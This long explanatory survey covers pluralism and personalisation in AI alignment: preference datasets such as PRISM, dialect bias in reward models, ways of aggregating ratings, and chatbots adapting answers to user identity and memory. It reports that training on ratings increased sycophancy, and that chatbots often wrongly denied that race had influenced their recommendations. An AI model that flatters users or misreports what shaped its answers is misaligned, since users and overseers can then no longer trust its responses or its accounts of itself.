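PRISM's participants were English speakers who did paid online tasks, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a later dataset that added ratings in French, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese. Language models also tend to give similar answers to the same question. Adding raters can't solve this problem, because raters can't express a preference for an answer they never see, just as women on the invented college's website couldn't click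 on a course it didn't show them. The dataset's designers therefore generated each set of answers so that including one made similar ones less likely to appear.

### What values the ratings carry

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, tried to identify the values in three widely used open datasets, from Anthropic, OpenAI and a project called Alpaca. Five researchers labelled 6,501 texts from Anthropic's dataset with one value each:

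| Value | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

They then trained a program on these labels and ran it on all three datasets. The same two values ranked highest in each. In a check of 500 results, 84% of the program's labels were correct.

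The table mostly describes what people talk to chatbots about. Obi and colleagues labelled the answers that raters had rejected along with those they had chosen, and in OpenAI's dataset they looked at only one answer from each pair, whether or not the rater had chosen it. The table would be the same if every rater had reversed every choice, so the tenfold gap between knowledge and justice isn't evidence of what raters care about. The gap still matters, because a reward model trained on few examples about justice has little basis for scoring answers on the subject.

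Testing the reward models themselves comes closer to showing what they learned from the ratings. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used translation rules to turn a standard set of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, into African American English. They then checked how often 17 reward models scored the preferred answer higher. All 17 did worse on the translated versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that gave out a number when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

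The reward models also scored the translated answers much lower than the originals. The quality of the translation may partly explain this, since speakers of the dialect had judged text from one of the translation tools to be only moderately natural. Another test used real tweets and transcribed speech in African American English, which people had rewritten in mainstream English. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American English and two showed no clear preference. However, these texts weren't answers, so they are an odd test of models built to score answers.

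When a question was in African American English, all 17 reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in African American English. Mire and colleagues see this as treating white speakers as the norm. They also cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English, so users don't always want replies in their own dialect.

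Newer evidence is less uniform. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) paired the same correct answer with standard English and African American English versions of a problem, then compared the scores from ten reward models. Eight scored the two versions differently, on average favouring standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning. All the effects were small.

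These results don't contradict the drop in accuracy. Elle changed the wording of the question, but training compares a model's answer only with other possible answers to the same question. If a reward model scores every answer to a question in African American English half a point lower, the best answer still scores highest. Mire and colleagues measured errors about which of two answers is better, which do affect training. But their evidence comes from older models and machine-translated text, so a test with questions and answers written by speakers of the dialect would provide stronger evidence than either study.

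Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of the reward model's values come from that language model rather than from raters. Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word in its vocabulary. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in this way before any training on human preferences.

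To rule out differences in the ratings as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, though it largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and two reward models that another team had trained by a different method still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000.

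The controlled comparison is strong evidence that a developer could recruit perfectly representative raters and still get a reward model that also reflects the text its base model was trained on. However, one-word answers are very different from advice about lending money, and nobody outside the large companies can test their private reward models in this way.

### Averaging over a more representative group

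One response to these problems is to keep a single pooled score but improve the mix of people whose ratings go into it. Supporters can argue that this is fairer, since everyone who has to live with a model should have a say in how it behaves. They can also point to evidence from Kirk and colleagues, who used PRISM to simulate different groups choosing one model for the whole country. Larger groups chose models that people liked better. When only men chose, everyone else tended to be worse off. When 100 white people chose, the average American seemed to do slightly better than with a representative group of 100, but Americans who weren't white did worse.

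A later experiment tested pooled ratings in actual training. For Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, 530 of the PRISM participants returned after two years and chatted with four models without knowing which was which. All but some versions of the fourth used the same small Llama model:

| Version | Chosen after one answer | Score out of 100, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
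| Trained on PRISM ratings, with adjustments for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Although the model trained on PRISM was a compromise between people from 75 countries, participants clearly preferred it to the generic model, which Meta had already trained on other people's preferences. Longer answers explain a good part of this. Training on PRISM had made the model wordier, and each additional 100 characters in a first answer raised the odds of a participant choosing that answer by 57%.

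A more representative group of raters doesn't help the 30% in the lending example, though. If the whole population splits 70 to 30, the raters will too, and the model will keep giving answer A.

A developer who wants to treat the minority better has to choose another way of combining ratings, and statistics won't make that choice. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's preferences doesn't avoid moral theory but "merely relocates it". Somebody still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure what they think and which procedure turns many opinions into one. Suppose 70 people give one set of scores to three answers and 30 people give another:

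| | Score from the 70 | Score from the 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Answer Q | 70 | 40 | 61 |
| Answer R | 50 | 60 | 53 |

A majority vote selects P. The highest average selects Q, because the 30 dislike P so much. A rule that protects whichever group fares worst selects R, since nobody scores it below 50. An ordinary reward model trained on paired comparisons would put P first, because 70 of the 100 people prefer it to either alternative. So a developer who uses the standard formula has picked something close to majority rule, perhaps without noticing. The other two rules compare scores across people, but one person's 60 may express as much enthusiasm as another's 80. The PRISM paper acknowledges this weakness in its slider scores.

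Baum and Slavkovik's objection doesn't show that averaging ratings is wrong, since elections also depend on contestable rules and few people think we should stop holding them. But voters generally know the rules of an election, whereas hardly anyone who uses a chatbot knows how its developer combined the ratings.

### Personalising within limits

If people disagree about what makes a good answer, a developer could stop looking for one that suits everyone. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare a shared model to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build well and others badly. For example, a language model that OpenAI trained to search the web described weddings mainly in Western terms. A personalised model could start from the user's culture. It could also work better for users with a particular dialect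 or disability, and give users some control over a technology that a few companies otherwise shape for everybody.

The training method needs only a small change. In PRISM-X, the model learned ten artificial words for each participant, which the software placed in front of that person's questions. Training minimised a mixture of two losses:

loss = −α × log(chance of this choice, given who made it) − (1 − α) × log(chance of this choice from a generic user)

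The method is ordinary pooled training when α is 0 and uses only the individual's preferences when α is 1. Suppose one man's past ratings suggest a 10% chance that he would prefer written terms for a family loan. For him the score difference is ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2, so training favours answer B when he asks and answer A for most other people.

In a 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues argue that users' choices should have limits, and propose three tiers of control. National or international rules come first, and nobody can override them. The company that provides the model may then add its own restrictions or requirements. Each user decides within those limits. For instance, a government might ban instructions for making weapons, a company might exclude sexual content, and a user might ask for blunt answers informed by her religion.

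So far the measured benefit of going from pooled to personal ratings is small. In PRISM-X the gain was about 1.5 points out of 100, and participants' rankings of the models after a full conversation showed no clear difference between the two. Perhaps people's preferences overlap more than their arguments suggest. The participants may also have raised the same subjects as two years earlier, which would have helped the pooled model. Although the share who used a language model every day had risen from 5% to 32%, 92% agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still described the behaviour they wanted. Personalising with written descriptions of the user did worse than no personalisation, largely because it led to shorter answers. Larger commercial models would probably make better use of the descriptions.

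The main objection to personalisation is its effect on people over time. Kirk and colleagues warn that a model fitted to one person may confirm her prejudices and narrow what she hears about, much as a personalised feed does. If enough people use such models, society may become more divided. Personalisation also requires people whom the default suits badly to give more feedback to get the same service, unless the model profiles them and infers what they want. Participants in PRISM-X rated methods that learn from deliberate feedback at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or demographic facts at 53. The next section covers how chatbots behave when they know who the user is.

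People can also dispute the limits. A user who disagrees with the company's tier can switch provider, if a better one exists, but the national tier settles moral disagreements for everyone. Personalisation reduces the number of questions that need a collective answer, but it does not resolve the hardest ones.

### Training towards what people aspire to

Averaging ratings and personalising to them both rest on the assumption that a preferred answer is a better one. In PRISM-X, training on ratings made models more sycophantic (more likely to flatter and agree) by half a point on a ten-point scale, and also more likely to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits even when the researchers controlled for answer length. They rewarded specific, concrete answers about twice as strongly as sycophancy, so the ratings carried some useful information. But the ratings came from short conversations,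 and quick approval can differ from considered judgement, as it does on social media.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as the goal. They argue that people's preferences often sustain things those same people want to escape, such as corruption. They also argue that faithfully representing every group's views on women or outsiders would offer people a choice of prejudices without ending prejudice.

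One proposal is to train models towards what people, on reflection, hope to get from an AI. The objective is competence, meaning that the model solves the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A developer could check medical advice against patients' health, and a forecast against what happened. A model may help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. Nor may it tell a patient a comforting lie that would improve his chances, because honesty limits how the model may succeed and is not weighed against other benefits. Within these constraints, models should adapt freely to language, custom and reasonable differences in values.

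PRISM's original survey gives this proposal some support that Kazeev and Phan don't mention. Participants from 75 countries rated in advance what mattered to them in a language model. They gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. They gave reflecting their own values an average of 54, and their answers varied widely.

Critics can say that the proposal replaces the public's judgement with Kazeev and Phan's. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever a company paid to rate answers. They also deny that the floor is just one culture's morality, because people can check accuracy and competence against facts and outcomes but can't check a view about gender roles that way.

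That reply works better for accuracy than for the rest. Advice about schooling can aim at earnings, independence or good citizenship, and Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines which outcome counts, so the advice again depends on preferences. The floor may also permit some of what they want it to exclude. They object to models that would endorse hitting children or treat same-sex attraction as an illness because local majorities do. But by their own account, smacking at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise gay sex. Evidence of harm gives a competent model good reason to advise against smacking. It is harder to see how accuracy, honesty and predictable laws would settle whether a gay couple deserves equal respect. A principle of equality would settle it, but that principle is a moral commitment rather than an external measurement.

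Some of their evidence about preferences is also weaker than it looks. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections was common, but people can say a practice is common and still hate it. A better example is their finding that fewer than half of Iraqis and Lebanese said taking a bribe was never justifiable.

The proposal is more like personalising within limits than its tone suggests, because both set a boundary and let people differ inside it. They would give different results for a user who wants a chatbot to tell her that her failing business is sound. The three tiers would allow this if the law and the company did, whereas Kazeev and Phan would forbid it whatever she preferred. Both would let the man who trusts his brother have answer B, as long as it didn't mislead him about the chance of losing his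 money.

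## Chatbots that adapt to who the user seems to be

A chatbot trained on everyone's pooled ratings can still give two people different answers to the same question. Its answer depends on all the text it has received, some of which may reveal or suggest who is asking.

### What a chatbot has to go on

Users often describe themselves. A woman might mention that she is 67, or ask for advice as a single parent. ChatGPT's custom instructions also let users write a description of themselves that applies to every conversation.

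Many chatbots also have user memory, stored facts that the chatbot reads before it answers. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and that the name was the most common single memory.

Users cannot easily predict what a chatbot will store. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025), two researchers opened new ChatGPT accounts and repeated four political opinions up to ten times, but ChatGPT stored none of them. When they then discussed abortion and gave reasons for their view, it saved a paragraph after eight messages about the user's strong support for abortion rights. It then stored an opinion on diversity programmes the first time they mentioned one. When they asked about other subjects, answers to the account with Republican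 opinions referred more to "economy" and "local", while answers to the one with Democratic opinions referred more to "democracy" and "global". Three accounts and eight questions are too few to show how common this is, but the study used the real memory feature, which most experiments only imitate.

A user who discloses nothing and switches memory off still provides clues, such as her dialect, her hobbies and the subjects she raises. Each clue makes some answers more likely, because the two tended to appear together in the training text. Roughly:

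chance of an answer = Σ (chance that the user belongs to group g) × (chance of that answer for group g)

Suppose a man says he enjoys designing clothes and asks for an evening class. In the training text, 80% of people who write about designing clothes are women, and 60% of women and 20% of men get advice to try jewellery-making. The chatbot would suggest jewellery-making with a probability of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. If he had said he was a man, the probability would drop to 20%, but its suggestion would still be a guess based on other men. Asking him what he likes to make might be better.

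Eloundou and colleagues give a stranger example from a version of GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning. When the question was "What is 44:4", it answered a user called Melissa with a ratio of adults to infants and a user called Anthony with an explanation about chromosomes. The finished model answered 11 to both. Nothing in the question suggested infants, although one pair of answers is weak evidence that the names caused the difference.

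### Telling a person from a group

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, separates three things that people often call personalisation. In customisation, users choose the settings. In adaptation, a machine responds to cues, often using patterns that hold for a whole population. The paper reserves "personalisation" for behaviour based on a model of the individual. By these definitions, a chatbot that suggests jewellery-making to a clothes designer because most clothes designers are women is adapting to a group rather than personalising.

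How to tell the two apart depends on whether identity is relevant to the question. If it isn't, researchers can change only the signs of identity, as they did with CVs, and compare the answers. For example, a patient's religion doesn't affect whether a headache needs a doctor, so any consistent difference in advice between religions is a mistake.

When identity may be relevant, adding evidence about the individual that conflicts with the usual pattern for the group can show whether a chatbot is adapting or stereotyping. A student who says she is Black and asks about universities might welcome some historically Black colleges in the list. If she adds that she wants to stay in Oregon, which has none, a chatbot that adapts to her will drop them, while one that applies a stereotype will keep suggesting them.

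Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, argue that identity should affect recommendations only when the user wants it to, and that the chatbot should tell the user when identity has affected them. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" has asked the chatbot to consider identity, while one who mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities has not.

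### Names, neighbourhoods and hobbies

For the OpenAI study, Eloundou and colleagues took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers with different names in ChatGPT's memory. They used a language model to judge whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype. One message asked for "ECE" projects, an abbreviation for both early childhood education and electrical and computer engineering. A pair that gave teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would count as a stereotype. But ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so such a pair could arise by chance. The researchers therefore calculated:

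net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

If men and women each got teaching projects half the time, 25% of pairs would fit the stereotype, 25% would reverse it, and the net rate would be zero. In a random sample of English messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% with every model. It was higher when users asked for a story, exceeding 2% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers, and found that training after pretraining had made these biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

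These results are reassuring about names in 2024, although human raters agreed with the language model's judgements less on race than on gender. A chatbot can also learn much more about someone than their name.

Kantharuban and colleagues tested more signals by sending seven chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for advice on universities or neighbourhoods. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race, some used a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, and some stated the user's race. The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in US government data.

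Stating a race had the largest effect, except for White users. Mentioning something associated with a group had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots often answered no when it had, so their answers were unreliable. For Black users, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 46.8% Black when it answered yes and 17.8% Black when it answered no. The average was 11.3% for requests with no sign of race.

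In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied what three small open models inferred about users. They wrote 14,000 conversations from templates, in which simulated users stated their age, gender, race or social class, or none of these, and then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. They checked which description of the user each model treated as most likely, and trained simple programs called probes to read the same information from the model's internal activity.

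When users had said nothing about who they were, stereotyped topics shifted all three models' inferences, particularly about gender and race. In some conversations the topics conflicted with what the user had said, which is close to the second part of the test above. All three models failed it for gender. Google's Gemma, for example, inferred that a man who talked about designing clothes was a woman. But a wrong inference inside a model doesn't always lead to a worse answer.

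Real conversations contain many such clues at once. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a question to the end of each conversation in the PRISM dataset. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The right answers did not depend on who was asking, and a doctor had checked that this was true of the medical questions.

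Llama 3 70B gave significantly different answers to Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance at the researchers' significance threshold. The models also tended to recommend lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and higher salaries to women than to men.

The differences were less dramatic than "half of the questions" suggests. For medicine and law, the researchers had selected questions on which each model was most uncertain, so a slight push could change the answer. The PRISM participants had also chosen their own subjects, so a model may have responded to what people talked about as much as to how they talked.

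### Emotional tests with a profile in memory

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether giving a chatbot a description of its user changes its answers to questions about somebody else. They gave 15 models a standard psychological test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, but in the paper's illustration, adding a profile of the user changes the model's answer to pride or relief.

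The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles. In one profile's advantaged version, the user holds a prestigious chair in history at an Ivy League university and has inherited wealth. In the disadvantaged version, the user teaches part-time at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. To make sure identity was irrelevant, the researchers asked people whether two users with such different backgrounds could reasonably give different answers to a question. They removed any question where at least 20% of the judgements were yes, which left 33 questions.

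Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from six of the models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
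| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

In the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about 11 points when it was given an advantaged user's profile and less than 3 more when the user was disadvantaged, so most of its loss came from having any profile at all. Other irrelevant text can lower accuracy even more. When Fang and colleagues put unrelated conversations before each question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 44%. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has absorbed social prejudice.

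The gap between the two profiles is better evidence of prejudice, because both versions add a similar amount of text. In follow-up checks, length, readability and emotional tone did not explain the differences. Seven models had a significant gap. Six of them did better with advantaged users, while Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged users and had the largest gap, at 6.9 points. A gap of five points is one or two questions out of 33.

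Where the models wrote out their reasoning, the researchers could see how the profiles had led to wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 had used irrelevant details about the user in 71% of its wrong answers with disadvantaged profiles and 93% of those with advantaged ones. For GPT-OSS 20B, which scored higher with profiles than without them, both figures were below 4%.

Fang and colleagues also built 81 profiles from combinations of age, gender, religion and race. No group got worse results from every model. Mistral Large 2 was about six points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones. On a second test, which asked for advice about the user's own emotions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse advice than men. Simple statements about income, education or disability made no significant difference in the three models tested. A detailed life story may have more effect than a simple statement,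 or ten profiles may have been too few to detect a difference.

### Answers that move towards the group

The best advice on careers or family life may depend on the user's values, so many developers give chatbots a short demographic profile of the user. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such profiles help a model infer the individual's values or only those typical of the group.

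The researchers sampled 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in many countries, and had seven models predict each person's answers to 55 questions. Each prediction used either a profile of the person, a conversation about careers or investments, or no information about the person. The profile listed age, education, occupation, continent, social class and whether the person was an immigrant. They measured alignment as the correlation between a person's real answers and the model's predictions.

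Profiles improved alignment in five of the seven models, by between 0.03 and 0.27. To see how, suppose two people have the same profile. On a ten-point question about whether competition is harmful, one answers 2, the other answers 8, and the middle answer for their group is 5. Without a profile, a model predicts 9 for both, with errors of 7 and 1, an average of 4. With a profile, it predicts 5 for both, with errors of 3 and 3, an average of 3. The average error is smaller, but the prediction for the second person is worse, and the model treats two people who disagree strongly as if they agreed.

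Zhong and colleagues measured this with a homogenisation rate:

homogenisation rate = share of people for whom (distance from prediction to group's middle answers) < (distance from own answers to group's middle answers)

In the example, the prediction of 5 is at the group's middle answer while both people are 3 points away, so both count as homogenised. When the researchers used the answers of another real person from the same group as the prediction, the rate was about 50%. With profiles it reached 83%:

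| Model | Alignment: no information | Profile | Conversation | Homogenisation: profile | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

A high homogenisation rate can result from sensible guessing. With only six facts about a stranger, it makes sense to guess near the average for similar people, and always choosing the group's middle answers would produce a rate close to 100%. But good guessing can't explain everything. Adding a profile reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions from 0.60 to 0.55, yet the model still homogenised 69% of people. The researchers also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to find the rates expected by chance. In five models, the real rates were significantly higher for all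 six characteristics.

Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced homogenisation in every model, from an average of 66% to 44%, but alignment was also lower with conversations than with profiles. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, it was lower than with no information at all. The predictions moved away from the group without getting closer to the person, so the fall in homogenisation alone doesn't seem to be enough reason to give chatbots a user's history in place of labels.

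This may be because the researchers had GPT-5 play each user and work from the same demographic profile, so the conversations contained no further evidence of what the real person valued. A model could pick up invented details from them and make predictions that were more varied but no more accurate.

The researchers also tested four models on 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three models' predictions were significantly further from the group averages than they were with profiles. This suggests that real conversation history also weakens the influence of group averages, but the test measured only distance from those averages, not whether the predictions matched what the participants believed.

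### Different signals, different results

Most of these experiments use only one signal of identity, such as a name, a statement or an old conversation, to represent a group. Two papers from January 2026 tested whether the choice of signal affects the result.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how each of several signals of a user's race or gender changed three models' answers to medical, salary and legal questions based on those from the Kearney study. The signals in its 14.8 million prompts were names, African American English, earlier conversations and memory notes such as "User is a Black male".

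The changes for Black and White users were almost identical when the type of signal was the same (a correlation of 0.98), while the changes for users of the same race had a correlation of only 0.66 when the type of signal differed. For example, adding a name to the memory mattered more than whether the name was typical of Black or White people.

Which group appeared better off also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question type, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results for race, and the same was true for gender. A researcher who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority result about the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time.

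Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six signals across seven models and about 10.5 million responses. They looked for significant differences by age, gender or race on eight sets of questions, making 24 combinations. Three of the signals gave these results:

| How the model received the signal | Combinations with a significant difference |
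|---|---|
| The user stated it before the question | 20 of 24 |
| An earlier conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
| A name in the instructions the model reads first | 1 of 24 |

People usually mention facts about themselves because they think those facts are relevant. A model may therefore treat "I am 60" as a request to consider age, even when the question has nothing to do with age. Weeber and colleagues conclude that experiments with such statements may overestimate how much identity affects ordinary conversations.

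The two papers seem to disagree in one respect because they compared different things. Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between signals, but they compared the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. Tonneau and colleagues compared the changes from each model's usual answer, which is a stricter test of whether two signals have the same effect.

The finding that names alone have little effect still holds, since OpenAI's study and both of these papers report it. So does the finding that explicit facts about a user can change answers that shouldn't depend on them. The criticism of explicit signals applies less to the Fang study, because stored memories are often explicit statements. But real memories are usually much shorter than the life stories it used, so the effects in ordinary use may be smaller. The homogenisation in the Zhong study should also occur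 in systems that use explicit profiles, though not necessarily in chatbots that only see how someone writes.

Kearney and colleagues' results hold only in part. Real conversations changed some answers in the Weeber study, but Tonneau and colleagues found almost no average difference between Black and White users when they used conversations as the signal. The evidence doesn't support general claims that chatbots favour one race or gender, because which group is favoured depends on the model, the question and the signal.

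A chatbot can give a user different advice because of how she writes, even if it has made no detectable inference about her race. OLMo 2, one of the models Tonneau and colleagues tested, never classified users of African American English as Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other models. OLMo 2 seems to have responded to the wording itself, rather than first inferring the user's group and then applying a stereotype.

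### Attempts to reduce stereotyping

Zhong and colleagues recommend that chatbots build a record of individual interactions instead of using demographic labels. The record may need to be long. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate was still above 80% after one or three exchanges, and dropped to 24% only with all five. For Qwen2.5-72B, even five exchanges made little difference. The record's contents also matter. When the researchers added notes about a person's values to the demographic profile, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81% to 93%, although the notes came from survey data that already reflected group differences.

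A chatbot could also read only the memories that seem relevant. Fang and colleagues tested this by retrieving the three sentences of each profile that best matched the question. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users fell from 6.7 points to 3.7 for Llama 4 Maverick but hardly changed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Retrieval can still select details that should not affect the answer.

More training might teach a model to ignore such details. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on about 500 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to emotions. In each pair, the better answer was correct and unaffected by the user's profile. For Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the emotional test rose from 53% to 64%, and a 5.5-point gap in favour of advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap in favour of disadvantaged ones. For Qwen3 1.7B, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became somewhat worse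 at following instructions. Developers would need to check that such training didn't make a chatbot ignore a user who asks it to remember her circumstances, since that request is also an instruction.

Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected mistaken inferences by adjusting the models' internal activity towards the identity the user had stated. This could stop a chatbot from assuming that a man who designs clothes is a woman, but it would not stop the chatbot from relying on stereotypes about men. Karvonen and Marks used a similar method on CV screeners, but to neutralise race and sex rather than to preserve a stated identity.

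Fang and colleagues suggest that developers audit a memory feature before release by checking whether it makes answers less accurate for some groups on questions where identity is irrelevant. The January 2026 papers imply that such an audit should test several realistic signals of identity and report each separately, because a chatbot could pass when the signal is a name but fail when it is dialect. The audit would also miss stereotyping on questions where identity is relevant but the chatbot gives it too much weight.

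Users can edit or switch off ChatGPT's memory. Kantharuban and colleagues object that the feature is on by default and that users have to look through it to find out what it has saved. They want chatbots to tell users when they have inferred something about their identity, and to let users decide whether it affects the answers. This control is harder to provide for inferences than for memories. A user can delete a note that says she is Black, but a chatbot may still infer it from the way she writes.

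### When identity should affect the answer

Removing every sign of identity would not make a chatbot neutral. In the Kantharuban study, White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, because the default recommendations already resembled those for White users. The universities GPT-4o recommended were on average 78% White when the request gave no sign of race, and 79% White when the user was White and GPT-4o denied having used race. Users from other groups had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that reflected their background.

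The share of a college's students who come from the user's own group is a crude measure of how good a recommendation it is, since many Black students may care more about cost or course. But a student who wants to attend a historically Black college has good reason to want the chatbot to consider her race.

Ignoring identity can be dangerous in medicine. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not signal an emergency for most men but can be symptoms of a heart attack in many women, so a chatbot that gave both the same advice could fail some women. They also found that, when users stated their age, several models told older users to seek medical help over 10 percentage points more often than younger ones. This is a bias because the questions were chosen so that age shouldn't matter, but the same caution might be sensible for other symptoms.

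Even when users ask a chatbot to consider their identity, its recommendations may reflect too narrow an idea of what people like them want. Kantharuban and colleagues looked at the neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago that chatbots recommended to users who said they were Black. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were home to more than half of the cities' Black residents, while those Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to 7.8%.

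## Whether it is wrong to rely on accurate records of an unjust past

A chatbot that assumes a male clothes designer is a woman has made an error, and better evidence about him could correct it. Some critics also object to decisions that involve no error. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes two ways past injustice can affect records.

Past injustice can make records inaccurate. If managers rate women below men who do equally good work, the performance reviews understate the women's ability. Arrests have similar faults as a measure of crime, and so do medical costs as a measure of illness.

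Injustice can also change people's lives in ways that accurate records reflect. A child whose school got less than its fair share of money may grow up with fewer skills, and a sound test will show this.

Better data corrects only inaccuracy. An employer can replace biased reviews with a fairer measure of work, but a better skills test only measures the effects of poor schooling more precisely. Hellman expects inaccuracy to decline as data collection improves, and thinks researchers have paid too little attention to the injustice that will remain.

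### When an action compounds an injustice

Her principle is that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that is a moral reason against the action. Other reasons can outweigh this one. The principle applies to anyone who deals with a victim, including people who had no part in the original wrong. It is separate from any duty to compensate victims or to build fairer institutions.

An actor compounds an injustice if the action deepens or prolongs the harm and the actor takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting.

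Suppose Amy's partner has abused her. Women in her position are more likely than others to die in the coming year, even if they leave, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more. The insurer's reason for charging more is the abuse itself, so Amy loses money because her partner injured her.

Aliyah's case is less direct. An employer turns her down because she lacks skills that her badly funded school never taught her. The employer may not know or care where she studied. Because the employer chooses its criteria and how much weight to give them, Hellman still holds it partly responsible for extending the harm, though less so than the state.

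The second condition excludes people who merely make a victim's life harder. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts an example from Hellman's earlier work of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor struggling after a robbery. The entrepreneur makes the effects of the robbery worse, but compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the competitor's resulting trouble was a reason for opening.

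Hellman thinks her principle is strong enough to rule out charging Amy more. The insurer could spread the cost across all its customers. If one customer in 100 had suffered abuse and cost an extra $300 a year to insure, each customer would pay $3 more a year. A company that did this alone might lose customers to cheaper rivals, so the solution may be a law that binds all insurers. She cites a count of 42 US states that have banned at least some insurance discrimination of this kind.

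She accepts that when employers hire, the principle may help only applicants whose skills fall slightly short. Other considerations can also override it entirely. For example, a person may justifiably leave a violent partner, even if the partner is violent because somebody once abused him.

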